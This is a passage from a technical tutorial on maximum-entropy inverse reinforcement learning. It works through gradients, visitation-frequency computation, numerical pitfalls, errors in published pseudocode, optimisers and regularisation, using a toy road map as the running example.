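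If the learner didn't update the visitation frequencies, it would keep repeating the first step. After ten steps the weights would be (0.33, −2.67). With those weights, the model visits X 0.96 times per trip and Y 0.11 times. The correct gradient there is (−0.26, +0.29), so the learner would be moving both weights in the wrong direction.

It may seem odd that the gradient has no term for the change in the policy, given that the policy depends on θ. The dual function explains why. For a map with certain outcomes, it is

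g(θ) = max_P [H(P) + θ · (Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) − μ_E)],

and L(θ) = −g(θ). At the maximum, a small change in P leaves the quantity in brackets the same to first order. Only the explicit θ contributes to the derivative, which is the model's counts minus the expert's. This argument, known as the envelope theorem, requires P to be the maximiser for the current θ. The training procedure that Gleave and Toyer describe therefore alternates between solving exactly for the policy and taking one gradient step on the weights.

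Recomputing the policy after every step takes the most computation in this method. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues warned that solving a full reinforcement-learning problem inside each update quickly becomes intractable. They trained in simulated houses divided into grids, where they knew the result of every action and could compute the policy exactly.

### Concavity and the condition for unique weights

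The second derivatives measure how fast the expected counts respond to the weights. Since log P(ζ | θ) = θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), the probability of a path changes at the rate

∂P(ζ | θ) / ∂θ_j = P(ζ | θ) (f_j(ζ) − E[f_j]),

where E denotes the average over paths under the model. Differentiating the gradient once more gives

∂²L / ∂θ_j ∂θ_k = −(E[f_j f_k] − E[f_j] E[f_k]) = −Cov(f_j, f_k).

The matrix of second derivatives is thus minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts. On the road map at zero weights, the count for each place has a variance of 2/9, and the covariance between the two counts is −1/9. The covariance is negative because a trip that passes one place is less likely to pass the other. Lowering the reward of Y by a small amount therefore raises the expected visits to X by about one ninth of that amount. In the first step, lowering Y's reward by 0.267 added about 0.030 visits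 to X, while raising X's own reward added only 0.007.

The log-likelihood is concave because its second derivative along any direction v in θ is −Var(v · f(ζ)), and a variance cannot be negative. Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood convex, as do Snoswell and colleagues, but the negative log-likelihood is the convex function. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* correctly states that the loss is convex in θ whenever the reward of a path is linear in θ.

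Every path has positive probability under the model, so the variance is zero only if v · f(ζ) has the same value on every path. Moving θ along v then changes no path's probability, as with the weight on a feature for arrival at G. If finite fitted weights exist, they are unique exactly when no combination of features is constant across all possible paths. Snoswell and colleagues' statement that the maximum-entropy approach identifies unique reward parameters is true only under this condition.

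The original road map satisfies this condition. A combination with coefficients a and b has the values a, b and a + b on the three routes, and these are equal only if a and b are both zero. If the road from Y to X closed, every trip would pass exactly one of the two places. Raising both weights by the same amount would then leave every prediction unchanged, and the nine trips on the remaining routes would determine only the difference θ_X − θ_Y = log 2. Predictions also stay the same under a shift when each state has its own free reward and all paths have the same length, because adding a constant to every reward then adds the same total to every path.

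Unique weights can still be very uncertain. A standard approximation estimates their sampling error by multiplying the covariance matrix of the feature counts at the fitted weights by the number of demonstrations, then inverting the result. For the ten trips, it gives the weight on X a standard error of about 1.15, which is larger in magnitude than the estimate of −1.10. The routes S-Y-X-G and S-Y-G differ only by a visit to X, so θ_X is the logarithm of the first route's probability divided by the second's. The error is large because the driver took S-Y-X-G only once.

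## Computing expected visitation frequencies

The gradient needs D(s), the expected number of visits to each state under the current weights. Ziebart and colleagues compute it in two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the goal and finds, for every state, the total weight of the paths from that state to the goal. These totals give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts where the trips start and moves probability along the roads using those action probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues compare the procedure to value iteration and to the forward-backward algorithm for conditional random fields, a family of models that label the items in a sequence.

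### The backward pass

Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from s to the goal G. Every such path collects R(s), takes some action and continues from the next state, so

Z(s) = exp(R(s)) Σ_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′), with Z(G) = exp(R(G)).

On the road map with three routes and all rewards at zero, every path has weight 1, so Z(s) is the number of routes from s to G. Z(G) = 1. The only road from X leads to G, so Z(X) = 1. Y has roads to G and X, so Z(Y) = 1 + 1 = 2. S has roads to X and Y, so Z(S) = 1 + 2 = 3.

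Write Z(s, a) for the part of Z(s) that comes from paths beginning with action a. The probability of the action is its share of the total:

π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).

At S, the driver turns towards Y with probability 2/3 and towards X with probability 1/3. At Y, the driver goes on to X with probability 1/2. The reward of the current state multiplies every Z(s, a) equally and cancels in the ratio, so it does not affect the driver's choice there unless the path can return to that state.

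When transitions are deterministic, these local choices give every path the same probability as the path model. The probability of a path is the product of the ratios exp(R(s)) Z(s′) / Z(s) along it. The intermediate Z terms cancel, leaving exp(total reward of the path) / Z(S). The choice probabilities at each junction depend on all the routes beyond it, which is why this policy does not have the bias of the local choice model. When transitions are random, the same recursion is only an approximation and gives too much weight to lucky outcomes.

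Z(S) is also the partition function of the whole model, so the backward pass also provides the log-likelihood, θ · μ_E − log Z(S). At the fitted weights, Z(S) = 5/9 and the log-likelihood is −0.90, which matches the value found earlier from the route probabilities.

### The forward pass

Let D_t(s) be the probability that the driver is in state s after t steps. D_0 is the distribution over starting states. After that,

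D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum leaves out s = G because trips end there. Adding up D_t(s) over all steps gives D(s).

On the road map at zero reward, all the probability starts at S. After the first step, 1/3 is at X and 2/3 is at Y. In the second step, the probability at X moves to G, while the probability at Y splits evenly, with 1/3 going to G and 1/3 to X. The 1/3 now at X reaches G in the third step. X has received 1/3 twice and Y has received 2/3 once, so D(X) = D(Y) = 2/3, which matches the expected counts found by listing the routes.

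| Place | Z at zero reward | D at zero reward | Z at the fitted weights | D at the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.7 |
| Y | 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.4 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 0.556 | 1 |

For features of transitions, the learner needs the expected number of times the driver uses a road, which is D(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). At the fitted weights, this is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for the road from Y to X, which matches the one trip in ten on which the driver took it.

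The complete procedure is short:

```
Backward pass
  Z(G) = exp(R(G)), and Z(s) = 0 for every other state
  repeat N times:
    for every state s except G and every action a:
      Z(s,a) = exp(R(s)) * sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) * Z(s')
    for every state s except G:
      Z(s) = sum over a of Z(s,a)

Action probabilities
  for every state s except G and every action a:
    pi(a|s) = Z(s,a) / Z(s)

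Forward pass
  D_0(s) = probability of starting in s
  for t = 0 to N-1, for every state s':
    D_{t+1}(s') = sum over s except G, and over a,
                  of D_t(s) * pi(a|s) * P(s'|s,a)

Total
  D(s) = D_0(s) + D_1(s) + ... + D_N(s)
```

### What the two passes cost

Each sweep of either pass uses every transition once. With Pittsburgh's 900,000 transitions, twenty backward sweeps take 18 million multiplications, whereas there are 3.5 billion twenty-step paths from a single starting point. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of sweeps, while the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. A map without loops needs only one sweep if the program handles the states in order, starting from those nearest the goal.

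An implementation can easily lose this advantage by looping over every pair of states, including pairs with no road between them. The forward pass in *irl_benchmark/irl/algorithms/me_irl.py*, part of an open-source Python benchmark, is clear and correct, but it does this through four nested loops over time steps, states, previous states and actions. That is harmless on a small grid, but with 300,000 states and three actions it would require 270 billion multiplications per time step instead of 900,000. A program for large maps has to store only the transitions that exist.

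Trips to different destinations require further computation, because Z(s) depends on the goal. Ziebart and colleagues treated each destination as a slightly different MDP and assumed that the reward weights were the same in all of them. Their training set was 20 per cent of the usable trips, or roughly 1,850, so a single gradient could require up to that many backward passes. Trips that share a destination can share both passes, since the forward pass accepts any mixture of starting points. For the taxi experiments, they summed over a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths up to a fixed length. This made training much faster and excluded many routes that go round in circles. As with the direct road from S to G, restricting the possible paths can change the fitted weights.

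The same file can also produce wrong frequencies because it takes its policy from whichever reinforcement-learning agent the user supplies, instead of computing it with a backward pass. If that agent returns only the single best route, the forward pass will count visits correctly, but for the wrong policy. At the fitted weights of the road map, the best route is S-X-G, with counts (1, 0), so the learner would compute a gradient of (−0.3, 0.4) where the true gradient is zero.

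### Working with logarithms

Partition values quickly leave the range of standard double precision, in which exp(x) becomes zero for x below about −745 and overflows for x above about 709. A fifteen-minute trip with a reward of −1 per second has weight exp(−900). The program stores zero for every route, and the action probabilities become zero divided by zero.

The remedy is to store V(s) = log Z(s) instead:

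V(s) = R(s) + log Σ_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)).

Before taking exponentials, the program subtracts the largest V(s′) from all the values, then adds it back after taking the logarithm. For two roads with values −900 and −901, the result is −900 + log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ −899.69, and no intermediate number is extreme. The action probabilities follow from differences between logarithms.

When outcomes are certain, the recursion is V(s) = R(s) + log Σ_a exp(V(s′)), where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This is called soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration uses the maximum of V(s′) over the actions instead of the logarithm of the sum. With zero reward on the road map, the ordinary value of S is 0, but its soft value is log 3 ≈ 1.10 because there are three routes from S.

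### When the sum over paths diverges

Logarithms cannot help if the partition function is infinite, as it can be at the corner with two streets that lead around a block and back. Call the corner C and its reward r, and let a third street lead to the goal, which has zero reward. The backward recursion is

Z(C) = exp(r) (1 + 2 Z(C)),

and solving it gives

Z(C) = exp(r) / (1 − 2 exp(r)).

At r = −1 the sum equals 1.39. The driver leaves for the goal with probability 1 − 2 exp(−1) ≈ 0.26 on each visit, and so makes 1 / 0.26 ≈ 3.8 visits on average. The sum converges only when r < −log 2 ≈ −0.69. At r = −0.5 it diverges, and the formula gives −2.85, which is impossible for a sum of positive numbers.

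For a larger map, let M be the matrix with entries M(s, s′) = exp(R(s)) Σ_a P(s′ | s, a), for states other than the goal. If every state can reach the goal, the sums are finite exactly when all eigenvalues of M are smaller than 1 in absolute value. A simpler sufficient condition is that each state's reward is less than −log of its number of actions. If each road segment has three ways out, which is the average in Pittsburgh, a reward below −log 3 ≈ −1.10 per segment keeps the sums finite. Starting the search at zero weights, as is common, can therefore make the sums infinite on a road network, because the number of routes grows with their length and long routes carry no penalty.

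Ziebart and colleagues argued that Z is finite at the fitted weights if every demonstration reaches the goal, but the search may try weights where Z is infinite before it gets there. Suppose the demonstrations average three visits to C. The matching reward is −log 3 ≈ −1.10. From r = −2 the model predicts 1.37 visits, so the gradient is 1.63, and adding all of it to r gives −0.37, where Z is infinite. The program should then reject the step and try a shorter one. A fixed penalty per road segment gives the learner a direct way to keep Z finite, since a large enough penalty always outweighs the growing number of routes. The Pittsburgh model had such a penalty, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving, although Ziebart and colleagues justify it as a way to penalise routes made of many short roads.

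A program that runs a fixed number of sweeps may not reveal that the sum diverges. At r = −0.5, every sweep returns a finite and slightly larger Z(C), and the probability of leaving C falls towards zero. Solving the recursion as a system of linear equations is a better check. If the driver can get from any non-goal state to any other, the solution always contains at least one negative value when the sum diverges, as it did at the corner.

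Close to the boundary, the sums are finite but slow to converge. At r = −0.7 the expected number of visits to C is 146. A forward pass that covers only the first hundred positions of the path would report about 73, even if the backward pass had fully converged. Solving linear equations avoids the cut-off here as well. Poupart (2021), in lecture slides for a University of Waterloo course, writes the visits as a recursion of this kind, which for a distribution over starting states and a random policy becomes

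D(s′) = D_0(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a D(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

With γ = 1 it gives the undiscounted visits to all states at once, provided that every trip eventually ends.

### Discounting does not guarantee convergence

The corner is a counterexample to the 2008 paper's claim that the partition function always converges when rewards are discounted. Discounting bounds the total reward of each path, but not the number of paths. With γ = 0.9 and r = −1, no path through C has a total reward below −10, so each has a weight of at least exp(−10). There are 2ⁿ paths with n laps, so the sum of the weights over all n is infinite. Without the discount, the sum was finite at the same reward because late laps reduce the total reward as much as early ones.

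Programs that use a discount usually apply it to the soft value instead, replacing V(s′) with γ V(s′) in the recursion. When outcomes are certain, this recursion always has a finite solution. At r = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, the driver leaves the corner on about 5 per cent of visits. But discounting the soft value changes the model, so that the randomness of later choices counts for less and paths with equal reward are no longer equally probable. On the road map at zero reward with γ = 0.9, S-X-G has probability 0.35 and the other two routes have probability 0.33 each. For trips that end at a goal, a per-step penalty solves the convergence problem without changing the path model.

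### Errors in the 2008 pseudocode

Anyone who implements the method from the paper that introduced it will run into trouble in the forward pass. In the notation used here, the printed step is

D_{t+1}(s) = Σ_a Σ_s′ D_t(s′) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

The two probabilities describe a move from s to s′, but the sum assigns the visits at s′ to s because the indices on the two D terms are swapped. On the road map, a program that followed this line would start with probability 1 at S and then assign visits to places whose roads lead to S. No roads lead to S, so all later values would be zero, and X and Y would receive no visits.

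*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* reprinted the algorithm ten years later with D_{t+1}(s′) correctly on the left, but still with D_t(s′) on the right, where D_t(s) belongs. This version also leaves X and Y without visits. The benchmark code correctly multiplies the previous state's frequency by the probability of moving from it to the next state. Ziebart and colleagues' program presumably did the same, since the printed step could hardly have produced their taxi results. The error therefore looks like a typesetting mistake rather than a flaw in the method.

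The 2008 version's starting values are a problem because Z is set to 1 for every state, not just the goal. After N sweeps, Z(s) includes all paths that reach the goal within N steps, plus every N-step sequence that has not reached it, as though that sequence had ended successfully at its last state.

On the road map this makes no difference, because every trip reaches G within three steps and none is left unfinished. At the corner with r = −1, ten sweeps starting from the goal alone give Z(C) = 1.33. Starting from 1 everywhere gives 1.37, which is closer to the limit of 1.39, because the unfinished sequences substitute for the longer trips that ten sweeps cannot reach. Setting every value to 1 also prevents division by zero at places more than N steps from the goal. For an endless horizon with a convergent sum, it is a sensible approximation whose error goes to zero as N grows.

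Giving every state a nonzero starting value can even be exact for a different kind of task. If an observer records an animal for exactly twenty steps, wherever it ends up, then every sequence of twenty steps is a complete path. The starting value should be exp(R(s)) instead of 1 if the feature counts include the last state. Two possible destinations with rewards 0 and 1 should likewise have starting values of exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, or the model won't reflect the driver's preference between them.

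*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* sets Z = 1 only for the terminal state, which is correct for trips that end at a goal with zero reward. The program must then hold that value fixed, because if the goal has no outgoing actions, updating it like any other state makes its Z an empty sum, which is zero. The zero spreads backwards, and after four sweeps every value on the road map is zero.

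Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by making the destination G an absorbing state, which the driver never leaves and which adds no further cost. Its Z stays at 1, but the forward pass counts a visit to G at every step until the horizon. With a horizon of three steps and zero reward, the model would visit G 1.67 times per trip, while the expert arrives once. The gradient for a feature marking arrival at G would then be −0.67, which is wrong. The benchmark code has an extra absorbing state and discards its visits before computing the gradient.

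### Exact frequencies for trips of limited length

The published algorithm and most implementations use one policy for the entire trip. But if trips have a maximum length, the correct policy depends on the number of steps left. For example, a driver at the corner who must arrive within one step has to leave it immediately. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed the published algorithms and available implementations and found that these compute the visitation frequencies only approximately.

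Their exact algorithm also passes messages forwards and backwards, but keeps track of path length. For trips that end at G after at most L steps, the calculation can be written as follows. Let B_n(s) be the total weight of paths from s that reach G in exactly n steps. B_0(G) = exp(R(G)), B_0 is zero for all other states, and for every state except G

B_{n+1}(s) = exp(R(s)) Σ_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) B_n(s′).

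B_n(G) is zero for n above 0, since a trip stops when it arrives. Let A_t(s) be the total weight of partial paths that arrive in s after t steps, not yet including the reward of s. A_0 is the starting distribution, and

A_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a A_t(s) exp(R(s)) P(s′ | s, a),

again leaving out s = G. The product A_t(s) B_{n−t}(s) is the weight of all n-step paths that are in s at step t. Adding these up over every t and n, and dividing by the weight of all paths, gives

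D(s) = (1/Z) Σ_{n=0}^{L} Σ_{t=0}^{n} A_t(s) B_{n−t}(s).

For X on the road map at zero reward, two of the products equal 1 and the rest are zero. The nonzero products correspond to the paths S-X-G, which reaches X after one step, and S-Y-X-G, which reaches it after two. Z is 3, so D(X) = 2/3.

The double sum makes the cost quadratic in the maximum length. For L = 100 it has 5,151 terms per state. Snoswell and colleagues reduce the cost to linear by padding: a trip that ends early continues in a dummy state with no reward until it has used all L steps. All paths then have the same length, and one sum over t is enough. The equivalent change to the equations is to replace the separate B_n with their running total, C_m(s) = B_0(s) + … + B_m(s), the weight of paths that finish within m steps:

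D(s) = (1/Z) Σ_{t=0}^{L} A_t(s) C_{L−t}(s).

This sum has 101 terms for L = 100.

When trips start in several places, the model can either predict the starting points or take them as given. Suppose half the trips start at S and half at Y, all rewards are zero, and S has three routes to G while Y has two. Dividing by a single Z for all paths would start 60 per cent of the model's trips at S, because more routes start there. Usually, though, the starting point is given rather than chosen by the driver. To keep the shares at one half, the program divides each A_0(s) by C_L(s) and drops the factor 1/Z. The simpler forward pass of 2008 already keeps the given shares, and the benchmark code takes them from the first states of the demonstrations.

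The corner shows roughly how large the errors are. Suppose r = −0.5 and every trip must reach the goal within five steps. This limit makes the sum over paths finite, and the exact expected number of visits is 3.38. The probability of leaving rises from 13 per cent on the first visit to 18, 27, 45 and finally 100 per cent. The first two methods in the table instead run five backward sweeps, use the same resulting action probabilities at every step and add up the visits from the start to the fifth step. The last column gives the reward that each method would infer from many trips averaging 3.38 visits.

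| Method | Visits to C at r = −0.5 | Inferred reward (true value −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 everywhere, one policy for all steps | 4.88 | −0.91 |
| Z = 1 at the goal only, one policy for all steps | 4.35 | −0.78 |
| Separate values for each number of steps left | 3.38 | −0.50 |

Correcting the starting values removes about a third of the error in the inferred reward, and the rest comes from using one policy throughout. More sweeps do not help if the forward pass is still cut short. The benchmark code, for example, stops the forward pass at the length of the longest demonstration, regardless of the agent's policy. With a fully converged backward pass and the same cut-off, the inferred reward would be −0.96. A driver who followed the resulting policy until reaching the goal would visit the corner 4.2 times on average, because the forward pass did not count the later laps.

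The corner example exaggerates the problem because the five-step limit affects a large share of the trips. At r = −1 with a horizon of a hundred steps, almost every trip ends long before the limit, and all three methods agree on 3.78 visits to many decimal places. Snoswell and colleagues reported that exact frequencies improved the learned rewards in their experiments, and that the algorithm could handle a large set of real driving data. A practitioner can check whether the approximation is adequate by doubling the horizon. If D(s) hardly changes, few trips reach the limit.

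## Updating the reward and solving for the policy again

For one set of weights, the backward and forward passes give the policy, the visitation frequencies and the log-likelihood. An outer loop uses these results to update the weights, then runs both passes again under the new reward. Gleave and Toyer write this loop in six lines but don't specify the step size or the stopping condition. If these are chosen badly, the loop can take hundreds more passes than it needs, or end with weights that reflect its settings more than the driver's trips, even when the gradient is correct.

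### The complete procedure

```
 1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations to get mu_E.
 2. Choose starting weights theta and a step size alpha.
 3. Compute the reward R(s) = theta . f(s) of every state.
 4. Backward pass: compute log Z and the policy pi(a|s).
 5. Forward pass: compute D(s), then mu = sum over s of D(s) f(s).
 6. Compute the objective and its gradient:
      J = theta . mu_E - log Z - penalty(theta)
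      g = mu_E - mu - (gradient of the penalty)
 7. In the first round only, compare g with finite differences of J.
 8. If every entry of g is smaller than the tolerance,
    stop and return theta and pi.
 9. Try theta + alpha * g. If J falls or Z is infinite there,
    halve alpha and try again.
10. Accept the new theta and go back to step 3.
```

When trips have different destinations, steps 4 and 5 run once for each destination, and log Z and μ become averages over the destinations, weighted by the number of trips to each.

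For a linear reward, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so the starting weights affect only the running time. Setting all weights to zero is a natural start on the road map. On a network with loops, it is safer to start with an equal penalty on every road segment, large enough to keep Z finite.

The check in step 7 needs only the backward pass. For each weight in turn, the program raises it by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares

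(J(θ_k + h) − J(θ_k − h)) / 2h

with entry k of the gradient. On the road map at zero weights, without a penalty and with h = 0.01, the log-likelihood is −1.098290 with the higher weight on X and −1.098957 with the lower one. The difference divided by 0.02 is 0.0333, the same as the driver's 0.7 visits minus the model's 0.667.

This check reveals that the published algorithms only approximate the visitation frequencies. At the corner with two loops, a reward of −0.5 and a limit of five steps, the finite difference of log Z gives 3.38 visits if the backward pass starts from the goal alone, but a forward pass that uses one policy for every step gives 4.35. Snoswell and colleagues report that Ziebart confirmed in correspondence that the published algorithms are approximate. The check cannot find a mistake that affects J and g equally, such as a road missing from the map or an error in μ_E.

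### The road map from start to finish

The table shows the loop running on the original three-route map, starting from zero weights, with a fixed step size of 1 and no penalty.

| Updates | θ_X | θ_Y | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Log-likelihood per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | −1.099 |
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.267 | 0.704 | 0.601 | −1.036 |
| 10 | −0.337 | −1.120 | 0.744 | 0.439 | −0.925 |
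| 100 | −1.09 | −1.78 | 0.700 | 0.400 | −0.898 |
| Optimum | −1.099 | −1.792 | 0.700 | 0.400 | −0.898 |

Visits to X exceed the driver's average from the first update, peak at 0.752 after the sixth, and then fall. At the optimum, the policy turns towards X at S with probability 0.6 and continues from Y to G with probability 0.75, matching the driver's frequencies. The ten trips together are about 7.4 times as probable under the final weights as under the starting weights.

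The first ten of the hundred updates bring the log-likelihood 86 per cent of the way to its maximum, but they move the weight on X less than a third of the way to its optimum. Every trip has to pass X or Y, so lowering both weights together changes the routes very little. The covariance matrix of the feature counts measures this effect. At the optimum, the variance of the counts is 0.044 along the direction that lowers both weights almost equally, and 0.406 at right angles to it. With a step size of 1, each update therefore removes only 4.4 per cent of the remaining error along the first direction, so each additional correct decimal place takes about 51 updates.

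### Larger steps and better directions

A larger step helps up to a point. Multiplying the first gradient by 10 gives weights of (0.33, −2.67) and lowers the log-likelihood from −1.099 to −1.279. Step 9 of the procedure rejects 10 and tries 5, which raises the log-likelihood to −0.980. If D is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two paths, the variance of the counts cannot exceed D²/4 in any direction, so every step size below 8/D² increases the log-likelihood. On the road map D² is 2, so the limit is 4. On a map with loops D may be infinite, and the program then has to find a step size by trial and rejection.

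The units of the features also affect the choice of step size. If an engineer measures distance on one road type in metres instead of kilometres, the gradient for that feature's weight becomes a thousand times larger and the correct weight becomes a thousand times smaller, so no single step size suits both that weight and the others. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation across the demonstrations usually removes most of the problem.

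Newton's method corrects for the slow direction by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Starting from zero weights on the road map, it reaches (−0.60, −1.50) after one step, (−1.07, −1.75) after two, and within 0.001 of the optimum in both weights after three. However, it needs the covariance of every pair of feature counts, which the forward pass does not provide. L-BFGS avoids this by estimating the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, which also accepts upper and lower bounds on the weights. Such bounds are useful on road networks, where an upper bound on each segment's reward can keep Z finite throughout the search.

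L-BFGS sets its step length by comparing the value of J with its gradient, so it needs both to be exact. Approximate visitation frequencies can make it stop early at the wrong weights. L-BFGS is also a poor choice when each update uses only a few trips, because the gradient then changes for reasons unrelated to the curvature. In that setting, plain gradient steps with a shrinking step size are safer. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a loop can converge even if it also estimates the policy update from samples.

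Ziebart and colleagues chose a different optimiser for the taxi data, the online exponentiated gradient, which updates the weights by multiplication. Write c_k = −θ_k for the cost of feature k. The update is

c_k ← c_k exp(α (μ_k − μ_E,k)).

If the model uses a kind of road more often than the drivers do, the update raises that road's cost by a percentage of its current value. When X and Y both have a cost of 1, the model visits each place 0.578 times per trip, and one update with α = 1 lowers the cost of X to 0.88 and raises the cost of Y to 1.19. For the same gradient, a cost of 0.01 changes a hundredth as much as a cost of 1, so features that start with small costs keep them unless the gradient persistently points in one direction. Ziebart and colleagues valued this effect, which resembles a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

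A cost that starts positive also stays positive. This suits a model of drivers who dislike every mile and every turn, but on the map with the direct road the correct weight on X is +0.85, which corresponds to a negative cost, and the update could only move the cost of X toward zero. The usual remedy is to include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, so that the difference between the two positive weights can have either sign.

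Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, recommend changing one weight at a time when there are very many features. They modelled where bird species live, and their possible outcomes were the cells of a map. The method is less attractive for routes because one pair of passes produces the gradient for all the weights, and changing only one weight would waste the rest of the gradient.

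### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop updating when each of the policy's feature counts μ is within a set tolerance of the expert's, μ_E. The policy's return is then close to the expert's under every reward with moderate weights. Setting the tolerance far below the sampling error of μ_E does not improve the policy. With ten trips, the standard error is roughly 0.15 for each place, and after ten updates the gaps are already down to 0.044 and 0.039.

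Interpreting the weights requires a stricter stopping rule. After ten updates, the weight on X is −0.34, which suggests a mild dislike, but the optimum is −1.10. Had the weights started at −3, the weight on X would still have been below −1.10 after ten updates. Stopping early therefore acts as regularisation towards the starting weights, and its strength depends on the step size. It is better to run the loop to convergence and add an explicit penalty if the weights are too uncertain.

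### An inner loop that picks the best route

Suppose a programmer replaces soft value iteration in step 4 with ordinary value iteration, which returns the best route under the current weights. The loop still runs without errors, but the policy's counts are now always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so they can never match the driver's (0.7, 0.4). The mismatch always has a length of at least 0.5, so the loop never meets its stopping rule.

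With a step size of 1 and the first tie going to S-X-G, the weights move from zero to (−0.3, 0.4), then to (0.4, −0.2), then to (0.1, 0.2), and so on. After ten updates they return to zero and the cycle repeats. During each cycle the best route is S-X-G six times, S-Y-G three times and S-Y-X-G once, the same counts as in the driver's ten trips, so the planner's average behavior matches the driver's exactly. However, neither the weights at any one update nor their average describe anything about the driver.

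The reason is that these updates follow the gradient of a different function. They minimise

max_ζ θ · f(ζ) − θ · μ_E,

which is the reward of the best route minus the average reward of the recorded trips. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the function is never negative. It is zero only where all three of the driver's routes tie for best, which on this map means θ = 0. A step size that shrinks over time would stop the cycling and bring the weights to zero, under which the driver has no preference at all.

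The correct loop minimises log Z − θ · μ_E. At zero weights, each of the three routes adds 1 to Z, so the objective is log 3 rather than zero. The loop can lower this value by making the recorded routes more probable than the average route.

Descriptions of the method can lead readers to make this mistake. In *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024) write that the update aligns the visitation frequencies of the "optimal policy" with those of the expert. A reader who took this literally would build the version that fails. Their simulated boat, which learned from 500 planned paths, apparently had a soft policy, since in one test it divided its visits between two routes to the empty berth.

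### Demonstrations that never vary

If all ten trips go S-X-G, no finite θ_Y is optimal, so even the correct loop keeps lowering it. The updates get smaller because the gradient shrinks as the model's visits to Y become rarer. With a step size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the loop stops after roughly a thousand updates, with θ_Y at about −7. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it takes roughly a million updates and reaches about −14. The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference in the reported dislike of Y comes only from the tolerance. Dudík and colleagues' theory allows for this by covering optima that a search approaches only in the limit.

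A penalty on the size of the weights solves the problem because the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, while the penalty increases without limit as the weights grow. The table compares an l1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, with an l2 penalty, proportional to the sum of their squares.

| Penalty | θ_X | θ_Y | Predicted share of S-X-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | grows slowly without limit | falls without limit | approaches 100% |
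| l1: 0.1 (\|θ_X\| + \|θ_Y\|) | 0 | −2.89 | 90% |
| l2: 0.05 (θ_X² + θ_Y²) | 0.65 | −1.88 | 81% |

With the l1 penalty, the weight on Y stops changing when the gradient of the log-likelihood has magnitude 0.1, which happens when the model still visits Y on 10 per cent of trips. The weight on X stays at zero because the gap between the model's visits to X and the driver's is at most 0.05, too small to overcome the penalty. The l2 penalty is weak near zero, so both weights become nonzero. Neither result matches the driver's counts exactly, so the guarantee of equal return becomes approximate.

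The l1 penalty has no derivative at zero, which causes a problem in step 6. A common solution is to write each weight as a_k − b_k, with a_k and b_k both at least zero, and use β(a_k + b_k) as the penalty. The objective is then smooth, and L-BFGS-B can enforce the lower bounds. For neural-network rewards, Wulfmeier and colleagues use weight decay, an l2 penalty on the network's parameters. This limits the rewards only indirectly, because each state's reward depends on many parameters.

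### How far to trust the expert's averages

The strength of the penalty can come from the sampling error. Suppose every feature count lies between 0 and 1 on every path, as it does on the road map, and the m trips are independent. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of one feature is off by more than β to 2 exp(−2mβ²). With n features, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than β is at most n times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for β gives

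β = √( log(2n/δ) / 2m ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within β of its true value. If the counts range up to C instead of 1, β is C times as large, so a map with loops needs a limit on trip length.

The number of features appears only inside the logarithm. The Pittsburgh model had 22 features and about 1,850 training trips. If the features are rescaled to between 0 and 1, β is 0.043 at δ = 0.05. With 22,000 features it would be 0.061, and about twice as many trips would bring it back to 0.043. Ziebart and colleagues write that techniques for margin-based and locally normalised models instead scale linearly in the number of features. However, the 25 taxi drivers each contributed many trips, so the trips were probably not independent, and the true errors are likely to be larger than the formula gives.

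Dudík and Schapire, in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, derive the l1 penalty from this uncertainty. They replace exact matching with the requirement

μ_E,k − β ≤ μ_k ≤ μ_E,k + β.

Each feature now has two inequality constraints, and each constraint has a multiplier that cannot be negative. Call them a_k for the lower limit and b_k for the upper limit. The Lagrangian is

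H(P) + Σ_k a_k (μ_k − μ_E,k + β) + Σ_k b_k (μ_E,k + β − μ_k).

Writing θ_k = a_k − b_k turns this into

H(P) + θ · (μ − μ_E) + β Σ_k (a_k + b_k).

The first two terms are the same as with exact matching. For a given θ_k, minimising over the multipliers sets either a_k or b_k to zero, so their sum is |θ_k|. The function to minimise is then log Z − θ · μ_E + β Σ_k |θ_k|. An l1 penalty of strength β is therefore equivalent to requiring each average to match only to within β. The weights that minimise this function are also the most probable weights under a prior that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The l2 penalty corresponds to a normal prior.

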